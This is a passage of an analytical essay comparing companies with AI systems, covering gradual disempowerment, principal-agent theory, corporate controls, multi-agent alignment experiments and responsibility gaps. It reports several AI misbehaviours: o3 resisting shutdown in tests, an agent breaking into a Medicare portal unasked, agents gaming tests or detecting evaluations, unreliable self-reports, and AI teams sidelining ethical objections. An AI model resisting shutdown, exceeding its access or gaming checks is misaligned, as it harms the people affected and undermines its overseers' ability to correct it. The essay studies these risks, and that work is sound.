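Companies also share some human values, because people run them. Whether an AI would share them depends on how closely training can reproduce them. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. For example, an AI that did not understand boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that leaving out the nose ruins a drawing of a face, but that AI trained on photographs hardly ever leaves it out. Her two critics worried instead that a trained AI would get ordinary cases right but unusual ones badly wrong. If people reward an AI whenever their instruments show that all is well, it may learn to tamper with the instruments. Managers falsify accounts for similar reasons, but they still have to live in the world that the accounts misrepresent.

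Another bad outcome is subjugation, which Kuipers feared instead of extinction. He thought that companies already use their wealth to influence how people vote, and that they keep their headquarters wherever the laws suit them. He asked whether humans still have the power to change those laws. He mentioned dairy cows because people in that position could be alive and well fed but unable to decide much about their future.

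### When companies and states no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and states have served people because they needed what people provide, and that AI could end that need. In their scenario, this could happen without sudden progress in AI, and without any AI rebelling or planning a takeover.

They start from the claim that economies and states, for all their faults, are fairly well aligned with human interests. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human participation. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because somebody else wants their work, even if nobody in the chain cares about the customer. In the United States, about 60% of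 national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

If the bakery's competitors replace their bakers and managers with cheaper, faster AI, the bakery has to do the same or close. Its former employees then have less to spend, so it sells more of its services to other automated companies, which also buy from one another. Kulveit and colleagues cite Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who in 2023 described the end of this process as a "production web" of companies that no longer need people as workers or customers, and therefore have no commercial reason to protect them. This could happen even if each AI in the web did exactly what its company asked.

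States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers reasons to educate their citizens and share power with them. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse an order. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for its police and administration could ignore its citizens even more easily.

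The outcome could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever, through shares or government payments, but have little say in the economy. In the absolute case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Owning shares might not prevent disempowerment. The English landed aristocracy was very rich when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

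People might ask the government to redistribute the wealth, but they would depend on the state for their income just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did. A country that refused to automate might fall behind one that automated.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses this scenario alongside a 2024 paper by Bales, which distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. AI systems could actively exercise power over them (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Gradual disempowerment could lead to incapacitation and disenfranchisement without domination.

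This matters for Grace's puzzle because human members make companies safer than the imagined AI, and companies will not necessarily always have them. The record covers companies that needed people, so it provides little evidence about how safe companies would be if they did not.

### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this, but holds that the most convincing versions depend on either misaligned AI or a few humans gaining too much power, and that an AI deliberately seeking power is a greater worry. Other critics have argued that if every AI faithfully served its user, people could ask where events were leading and act on the advice. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked who would ask. An honest AI might also answer that the user's country needs a radically different government, but that answer would not tell the user how to get one. In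 a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author agreed that it should have said more about how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover, and gave the increased risk of a takeover as one reason to care about the process.

The starting claim is also open to dispute. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and his co-authors may be too generous in assuming that institutions are aligned well enough today for people to notice and correct what goes wrong. If institutions are less well aligned than that, people have less to lose than Kulveit and his co-authors suppose, but they are also less likely to stop the process in time.

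Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious resistance. He points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists, and this upheaval might change or reverse the course of events. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

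History partly supports him, since people resisted companies and won shorter hours and safer factories. But they often won by striking, which works only while the employer needs them. Kulveit and his colleagues can therefore accept that people will resist and still doubt that they will succeed once AI can do the work. If both sides are right, how early people act matters a great deal.

*Position* (2026) makes this argument about taxes. It proposes a token tax, a tax on AI use named after the small pieces of text that language models process. It urges governments to introduce the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for people's needs, but it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, much as rentier states depend on oil. That need not end democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but its voters still pay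 taxes, and its judges, soldiers and officials are still people.

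## Control: what restrains companies, and would it restrain AI?

Voters, judges and officials restrain a government because it needs their cooperation. Staff, owners, auditors and competitors restrain a company in much the same way. People who want to apply the corporation analogy in practice hope to adapt these restraints to AI, but each restraint depends on a condition that companies usually meet and AI systems may not.

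| What restrains a company | Nearest counterpart for AI | What the counterpart depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and boards, who can replace managers | Developers and users, who can correct, retrain or switch off a system | They notice the problem in time, and the system cannot stop them |
| Contracts and pay | Rewards in training, and instructions | The reward reflects what people want, including what nobody measures |
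| Audit and disclosure | Safety tests, monitoring and records of what the system did | The system cannot recognise a test or influence whoever checks it |
| Fines and liability | Penalties for the developer or user | A court can trace the harm to them, and they can change how the system behaves |
| Rivals | Other companies and other AI systems | The rivals are about equally strong and do not collude |
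| Staff who refuse or report wrongdoing | AI agents that refuse or raise concerns | The refusal stops the work, or reaches somebody who can stop it |

### Boards, auditors and courts

A board can dismiss a bad manager only if it finds out what the manager is doing, so American courts expect directors to set up some way of hearing about serious risks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which a shareholder sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to its products. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

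Directors may know even less about AI. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use AI agents without approval, and that directors often don't know. This is their understanding, not a measurement, and it helps their case for their own scheme to register AI agents. Still, nobody can correct or switch off an agent they don't know about. Dismissing a manager also works because the bank and her former colleagues recognise the board's authority. Switching off an AI agent depends on controlling the computers it runs on, and OpenAI's o3 interfered with attempts to shut it down in most of Palisade Research's test runs.

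An audit works only if the company behaves the same way when nobody is looking. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only then, and researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI system that can tell a safety test from real use creates the same problem for its testers. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which models long-lived AI assistants, adds that independent checks lose their value if the agent can influence which check it faces. The paper leaves that possibility out of its model, though companies have long chosen and paid their own auditors.

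Auditors can also interview staff, but an AI agent's account of itself may be unreliable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared pairs of AI agents with pairs of people making risky decisions together. The agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but they showed little sign of the mutual adjustment that people made. What the agents said about who was responsible also had little to do with how far they had compromised. The paper recommends checking what agents do from one decision to the next instead of relying on their reports.

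A fine restrains a company because its owners want the money and can put pressure on its managers. Most AI systems own nothing, so a court has to penalise the company that built or used the system and rely on that company to change it. On 16 November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI after incidents that included its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The state alleged that OpenAI had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. The law's most drastic penalty for a company is to dissolve it, and deleting a model is only a weak equivalent if somebody else has already copied it.

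### Pay tied to a number

Owners who cannot always watch a manager can try to make her want what they want, usually by tying her pay to results. Economists study this with the principal-agent model, in which the principal chooses how to pay the agent, and the agent then does whatever suits the agent best. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2026) lists three problems with the principal's information. The owners may not see what the manager does (moral hazard), may not know how able she was when they hired her (adverse selection), or may know what happened but be unable to prove it in court (non-verifiability).

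To illustrate moral hazard, suppose the manager of one of the bakery's shops works eight hours a day. Each hour she spends selling adds £50 to the shop's recorded profit. Each of her first two hours of cleaning is worth £100 to the owners because it keeps customers from falling ill, but this benefit never appears in the accounts. Any further cleaning has no benefit.

The owners see only the recorded profit, and they can pay her a share of it on top of her salary. She dislikes a dirty kitchen enough to give up as much as £4 of bonus for each of the two useful hours of cleaning. Without a bonus she has no particular reason to sell, so she divides the day evenly.

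| Bonus | Hours selling | Hours cleaning | Recorded profit | Value of cleaning | Bonus paid | Owners' real gain before salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | £200 | £200 | £0 | £400 |
| 6% | 6 | 2 | £300 | £200 | £18 | £482 |
| 10% | 8 | 0 | £400 | £0 | £40 | £360 |

A 6% bonus pays her £3 for an hour of selling. She gives up the useless cleaning but keeps the two hours that matter to her. At 10%, an hour of selling pays £5, more than the £4 a clean kitchen is worth to her, so she stops cleaning altogether. The owners would have done better with no bonus. But the accounts show the highest profit at 10%, so owners who trusted them would choose the worst of the three schemes.

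The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved a general version of this result in 1991. When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, it can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable ones. For example, the American bank Wells Fargo set demanding sales targets for its staff, and they opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised, which proved expensive for the bank.

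*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies the result to AI. Concentrating rewards on what a developer can measure may make a system worse at what the developer cannot measure. For example, a developer who rewards a programming agent for passing tests may get code that passes the tests and does little else. The reward in training corresponds to the bonus in the bakery example, and any other habits the model has acquired in training correspond to the manager's dislike of dirt. That dislike, valued at £4, protects the owners in the 6% case, although they did nothing to produce it.

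### Could market prices restrain AI agents?

Competition punishes a bakery that wastes its staff's time. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether competition would also restrain AI agents that waste computing power. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, but the views in the paper are his own.

In his model, each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent can use the capacity for productive work or divert some of it to an unauthorised task that earns it a "proxy score", such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. It values both the firm's expected profit and the score. Each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before, so the agent diverts capacity until

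*v* = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

Here *v* is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work, *b* is the amount the agent diverts, and *ψ* and *b*₀ are constants that describe how much the agent values the score. Suppose *ψ* is 12 and *b*₀ is 1. The agent diverts 5 units if another unit of useful work is worth 2, 3 units if it is worth 3, and 2 units if it is worth 4.

When agents across the economy divert more, this affects *v* in two ways. Firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which raises *v* and discourages further diversion. But more diversion also increases the chance of a disaster that would destroy part of every firm's output. This lowers *v*, because the firms would lose income while the agents would keep their scores. Depending on which effect is stronger, the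 same economy can settle into a state with little diversion or a great deal.

Pinter asked several AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, since the values are guesses by the kind of system whose behaviour is in question. The restraint also exists only because Pinter's agents care about profit. Under his formula, an agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to prices. Even when the restraint succeeds, it works by cutting workers' wages.

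### What the contract leaves out

The bakery's owners could avoid the trouble with bonuses if they could write what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons nobody can write one, and find a parallel for each in the design of AI rewards. People cannot think of everything, and drafting takes time. Some things matter but no court could verify them, just as no known training method can teach certain goals. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

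Their main argument is about what fills the gaps. An earlier paper on AI safety had described a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room and learns its route while the room is empty. When someone later puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A person with the same contract, paid for each box and told nothing about vases, would walk round it.

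Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference by saying that her contract includes implied terms, which come from law and custom, as well as written ones. If she breaks the vase, her employer may deduct the cost or dismiss her, other people may hear about it, and she will probably feel ashamed. She does not need a written rule about vases, because she can predict how people would react.

A longer list of rules would not give the robot the same ability, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for patients who are bleeding to death, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods, they may care very much. The robot would therefore need to predict whether the community around it would condemn an action, and count that condemnation against the action.

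In 2019 both abilities seemed remote. Language models, which are trained on human writing, have since made the prediction much easier. If asked whether a removal worker should smash a vase, a current model will give a sensible answer. It is less clear whether the model will apply that knowledge when its instructions mention only boxes, particularly if another AI wrote them.

Renegotiation may also be harder with an AI. When a contract requires the wrong thing, the employer normally has to offer the worker something to change it, and the two bargain from the terms of the old contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, more speculatively, that people might similarly have to "buy out" a very capable AI by giving it a reason to let them replace its original reward function with a better one.

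### Where the economic model fits badly

Economists have studied principals and agents for decades without concluding that delegation leads to catastrophe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano does not fit this large literature on agency failures. In the scenario, AI systems learn to game whatever standards people set, gradually gain influence, and eventually leave humans unable to regain control. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents betray their principals whenever they can get away with it. On his view, the literature is reassuring only if institutions or rivals will be able to catch and punish powerful AIs.

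Carlier and Davidson examined the dispute and consulted several economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They focused on agency rents, which are what an agent gains beyond the minimum it would have accepted for the work. If the bakery's manager would have taken the job for £30,000 but earns £33,000 because the owners can't watch her, her rent is £3,000.

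Hanson had taken Christiano to be predicting enormous rents, but Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he was not. AIs could collect ordinary rents for years, then use the influence they had bought to do the damage later. The agency literature covers how much an agent can extract, but not what the agent does with it. If the manager uses her £3,000 to attack the owners, the rent in the model is still £3,000.

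They also found that the models assume away much of what people fear about AI:

- Economists rarely study a principal who is less capable than the agent. Despite an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the one who reasoned less well.
- Nearly all the models take it for granted that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a machine that reverses the acidification of the oceans through a chemical reaction that also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. If nobody knows that such an action exists, nobody can write a contract against it.
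- Results depend heavily on the details of each model, so a finding about sales staff may not apply to anything else.
- Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract.

Hanson answered in the comments that ordinary agency relationships are also full of things the principal hasn't thought of, and that people who think AI is radically different should build models that show it. This is a fair demand, but a model cannot establish how likely an unforeseen action is, because the modeler has to assume that likelihood.

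The least serious problem on Carlier and Davidson's list was that AIs do not work for wages. They thought economists could replace the wage with something else an AI might want, such as computing power. This assumes that an AI has settled wants, as people do. The bakery's manager wanted money and a clean kitchen before she met the owners, who can only work around those wants. LaCroix points out that an AI agent has no such interests of its own, because people program its objectives. Unlike employers, developers can therefore try to change what the agent pursues instead of paying it to behave. But its aims may be less stable than an employee's. In So's experiment, a sentence about profit in the prompt was enough to shift some of the models.

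*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends the economic model. It proposes treating an AI agent as though it maximised its payment minus the cost of doing the task, and steering it with contracts that pay for performance. The paper admits that this partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them, and its argument is strongest as an argument about those companies. A provider that charges a fixed price saves money if its model spends less time thinking. A contract that pays by results would give the provider a reason to let the model think for longer, whether or not the model itself wants anything.

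There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents themselves respond to incentives. In an experiment with 60 tasks and two language models, each run once under each condition, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* found that what an agent says can differ from how it allocates its effort. No money changed hands, and the paper does not claim that an agent wants a longer contract or feels loyal.

But pay is only part of the model. Hidden information may be a problem between AIs even if pay is irrelevant to them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that an AI agent that delegates work to another is in the same position as a company's owners, because it cannot see everything the other agent knows or does. The best evidence on how such delegation works out comes from experiments with teams of AI agents.

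### An experiment with AI organisations

Wrongdoing in a company usually needs many people's help, and any of them may refuse. A team of well-behaved AI agents could be safer than one agent for a similar reason, since each can catch the others' mistakes. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They define an AI organisation as several AI agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal.

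They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to AI organisations. Ten asked a consultancy for a business proposal and were each modelled on an American enforcement case, including Volkswagen's emissions cheating and Wells Fargo's false accounts. The other two asked a software team to write a program, either to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In every task, a solution could help the business more by being worse for other people.

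Seven AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and, separately, on ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also told the single agent which roles the organisation had and asked it to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations across the ten consultancy tasks. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals counted as almost perfectly ethical. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. The organisations' proposals were, however, better for business.

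In one task, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits by 25%. Its data showed that poorer customers and some minority communities often refinanced or paid late fees, and brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent as others. A single agent declined to exploit them and suggested a different strategy, which scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed targeting postcodes where households earned less than $45,000. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, and the organisation responded by adding a file of business justifications to show regulators. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

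### How the objections disappeared

The researchers read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. In the consultancy, some agents objected by email, but the others ignored them, then stopped writing to them and passed their work to agents who were willing to help. The agent who wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from those who had agreed to take part. Some agents accepted a harmful idea and only added a warning, apparently because training had made them helpful to whoever asked, including other agents.

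Narrow tasks did as much damage. When a manager agent divided the work, an agent assigned a financial projection produced it without considering who would be harmed. Agents with broad roles raised concerns more often, and single agents, which saw the whole problem, always discussed the ethics. Each subtask was in effect an incomplete contract. The manager left out the ethical constraint, and the agent did not supply it, though the person carrying boxes would have.

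On the news task, an agent in one organisation promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Of the 50 articles it recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. This looks as much like a programming error as an ethical failure, and Shen and colleagues accept that poor coordination can cause both. Reviewers might have caught it, but in these teams they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

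Other research suggests that AI teams make poor use of what their members know. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic on hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group has evidence the others lack, and the group must combine it to find the right answer. The agents failed to combine their evidence, and in separate experiments, prompting agents to work as a hierarchy changed little. Groups of people are also known to be bad at such tasks.

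### How far the result holds

The AI graders might simply have preferred cautious language, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the consultancy proposals. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal and were asked to judge what would happen if the client carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap was somewhat smaller with human raters but still large. The raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

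The result varies much more between models. Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. The gap almost closed for the newer Opus 4.5 on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed just as large on the news task. GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, because its single agents also scored low on ethics. Neither did GPT-5-mini, whose organisations were often less effective than its single agents, partly because they failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI did not train the GPT models on Claude's constitution, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published rules. They found differences in only some scenarios.

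Shen and colleagues studied two kinds of work and do not claim that every AI organisation behaves worse than its members. By "ethics" they mean compliance with a developer's published rules. How the agents were arranged seemed to matter little. They tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with several structures, and found no design that removed the problem.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, makes the improvement in Opus 4.5 look less secure. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Anthropic models. In the sepsis task, a program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program that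 kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients and had to miss at least half the cases.

The models' teams caught fewer cases than their single agents did:

| Model | Cases caught by the team, compared with the single agent |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 percentage points fewer |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point fewer |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points fewer |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points fewer |
| Mythos Preview | 59 points fewer |

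Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five, and on another task it had the smallest gap. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from how its model behaves alone, or even from how the same team behaved on a different task.

### The same failures among people

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a group can assume that somebody else will act. In an experiment published in 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it.

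The AI programmers behaved similarly. In a team, they were less likely to test the finished program on patients' data. If they found that it missed sepsis cases, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

Human organisations also ignore warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection. Vaughan found that the people involved had not knowingly traded lives for money, but had come to accept small signs of damage as normal over several years, while following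 their own procedures.

Some of the causes differ, however. Employees often keep quiet because they fear for their jobs or do not want to look disloyal, so governments protect whistleblowers from dismissal. Protecting the AI agents from retaliation would not help, because they had no jobs to lose and mostly stayed within their assigned tasks. Developers train them to do this, usually for good reason, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause harm.

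Some forms of supervision worked more reliably than others. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either. The most dependable remedy combined two measures. The manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one agent took charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anybody's code. Teams with both measures caught about as many cases as single agents did.

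Companies appoint safety officers for much the same reason, but they are also restrained by employees' power to refuse orders and report wrongdoing, which the experiments did not reproduce. A baker who refuses to sell contaminated bread is expensive to replace at short notice, and if the owners dismiss her, she can go to a newspaper or a food inspector. The agents in the AI consultancy could write only to the colleagues on their contact lists, and the other agents lost almost nothing by leaving them out.

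## Responsibility and moral standing

The AI programmers who left missed sepsis cases to their colleagues were working on a test problem, so nobody had to answer for the result. In a real hospital somebody would have to, but it might be hard to find anyone who had done enough wrong to deserve the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly be held fully responsible.

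List adopts a more exact definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists when all of the following are true:

- Something that can act, but that people do not treat as responsible for its actions, does X.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for X.
- If an ordinary person had done X, that person would have been responsible.

A hurricane can also cause damage that is nobody's fault, but a hurricane does not act, so it leaves no gap in this sense.

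### A ferry and a web portal

Pettit's example of a corporate responsibility gap is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, but the officer supervising the loading thought he had seen the crewman coming. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Following the company's usual practice, he assumed they were shut because nobody had reported a problem. Other captains had asked for a warning light, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company.

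Each of these people did something wrong, but no one's wrongdoing seems proportionate to 193 deaths. Prosecutors charged the company and several individuals with manslaughter. Under English law at the time, a court could convict a company only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty, and the trial collapsed in 1990. Parliament partly fixed this in 2007 with a new offence of corporate manslaughter, which lets a jury convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its work, even if no single manager is guilty.

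The AI case dates from June 2026. While testing an unreleased model, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on skin medicines in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although nobody had asked it to. It ran commands there, read non-public files and saved files of its own. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

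A human researcher who did this would be responsible for it, and few people would blame the software. There was therefore a responsibility gap only if no one else was fully responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot in principle predict what a learning machine will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. But List doubts that unpredictability is enough of an excuse. A man who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but he is still to blame. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, similarly says that an agent's autonomy begins with the tasks, tools and access that people give it.

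In both cases, anyone who looks for a guilty individual will probably find a gap in responsibility, but the gap is smaller once they also consider the company. OpenAI chose the task and ran the test, and for weeks it did not notice that the agent had broken into a foreign government's server.

The delay in reporting the break-in is easier to judge because people decided when to report it, so there is no gap in responsibility to explain. Stone (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI did not intend what its software did, but was responsible for telling the government once it knew. The agent got in on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August. It then took another 30 days to send an email to a publicly listed address.

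### How OpenAI answered for it

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his appearance before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October with an apology, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He called the break-in accidental and the company's response "not good enough". He also agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

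Kwon said that OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers because staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that it had just told the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. Members of parliament could complain to the company, hear its reasons and get it to change its procedures, which they could not have done with the agent.

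A criminal conviction would be harder to get. Under the Australian Criminal Code, accessing restricted data is an offence only if somebody intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI or its staff had that intention and knowledge. The Code goes further than English law did in 1990, because a court can attribute fault to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported calls for a prosecution. But HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

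In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. The recommendations include compulsory reporting of such breaches and, according to HeadTopics, work on a possible offence of failing to prevent them. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. If someone working for a company bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty even if no director knew, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version could work the same way, with the court examining the developer's precautions instead of looking for a guilty mind.

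### Who is fit to be responsible

List warns against blaming something merely because there is blame left over. He follows Pettit in setting three conditions for a fit bearer of responsibility:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge whether its options are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make such judgments, or reasonable access to it.
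- **Control:** it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

A fox that kills a hen is an intentional agent, but it fails the first condition.

List thinks that well-organised companies meet all three. They have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge them with moral reasons and get reasons back, which Pettit calls being "conversable". For List, it is enough that the company as a whole responds to reasons, even if it does so only because its staff do. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess go further, arguing that a company can have a working equivalent of guilt if it acknowledges a wrong, makes amends and changes its conduct. Kuipers thought that companies could not feel guilt, but both views can be right if guilt has a function that is separate from the feeling.

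The ferry company is an awkward case because the worse a company's procedures are, the less clearly it meets the conditions for responsibility, so the sloppiest companies might escape blame. List and Pettit reply that holding a group responsible can help make it fit for responsibility, much as parents treat teenagers as slightly more responsible than they are to help them become so. List also thinks regulators should refuse to license powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings until those organisations have the necessary structures.

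In 2021 List thought AI systems were a long way from moral agency, but language models have since come closer. A current model can explain why it is wrong to break into a government server, consider a counterargument and revise its view. It is less certain to act on that judgment, since some agents in the AI consultancy recognised a plan as harmful and still helped with it. Knowledge is usually the easiest condition for a model to meet, though an agent in a test may not know whether the websites it visits are real. Control is harder to assess, because a profit mandate easily swayed some models. Present systems seem to meet List's conditions only in part, and not reliably enough to excuse the humans around them.

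### Moral machines or someone to pay

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance and war, only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility for what it does. He wants to stop companies from giving risky decisions to software and then claiming that "the algorithm did it".

Developers could make a system moral by programming rules into it or by training it on examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to check in advance than training, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality, and training may come closer to human judgment. List also supports an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that would let investigators reconstruct a decision. Where moral AI is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm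 the system does, even if they were not at fault. Food producers already face such liability and insure themselves against it.

The legal philosopher Michael Da Silva disputes both options in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022). He argues that requiring AI to be moral could keep very useful tools from patients. Doctors often make mistakes, and a diagnostic system could make fewer without understanding right and wrong. A regulator can test such a system and withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

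Da Silva thinks strict liability is unfair. List recognises AI systems as separate agents because the humans involved are not fully responsible for what the systems do, but strict liability makes those humans pay for all the harm. The sums could also be far larger than in food cases, for example after a mistaken military strike. For medical AI, Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, which would compensate every injured patient without making anyone liable.

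Strict liability for AI errors may lead a hospital to keep its doctors even when an AI system would do less harm. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 10,000 patients a year, and each wrong diagnosis does £20,000 of harm. Its doctors get 300 wrong but owe compensation only where they were negligent, say in 30 cases, for a total of £600,000. An AI system would get 100 wrong, and under strict liability its operator would pay for all of them, a total of £2 million. The AI would do a third of the harm but cost over three times as much in compensation.

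This supports Da Silva, but it also shows that the existing rules oddly leave patients to bear the other £5.4 million of harm done by the doctors. The operator could recover its £2 million by charging £200 more per diagnosis, so that everyone who benefits from the system shares the cost. A no-fault fund would spread the cost similarly, but an operator that halved its errors would save nothing on compensation unless contributions depended on each operator's record. Da Silva's complaint about unfairness is stronger when liability carries blame or punishment than when it only determines who pays.

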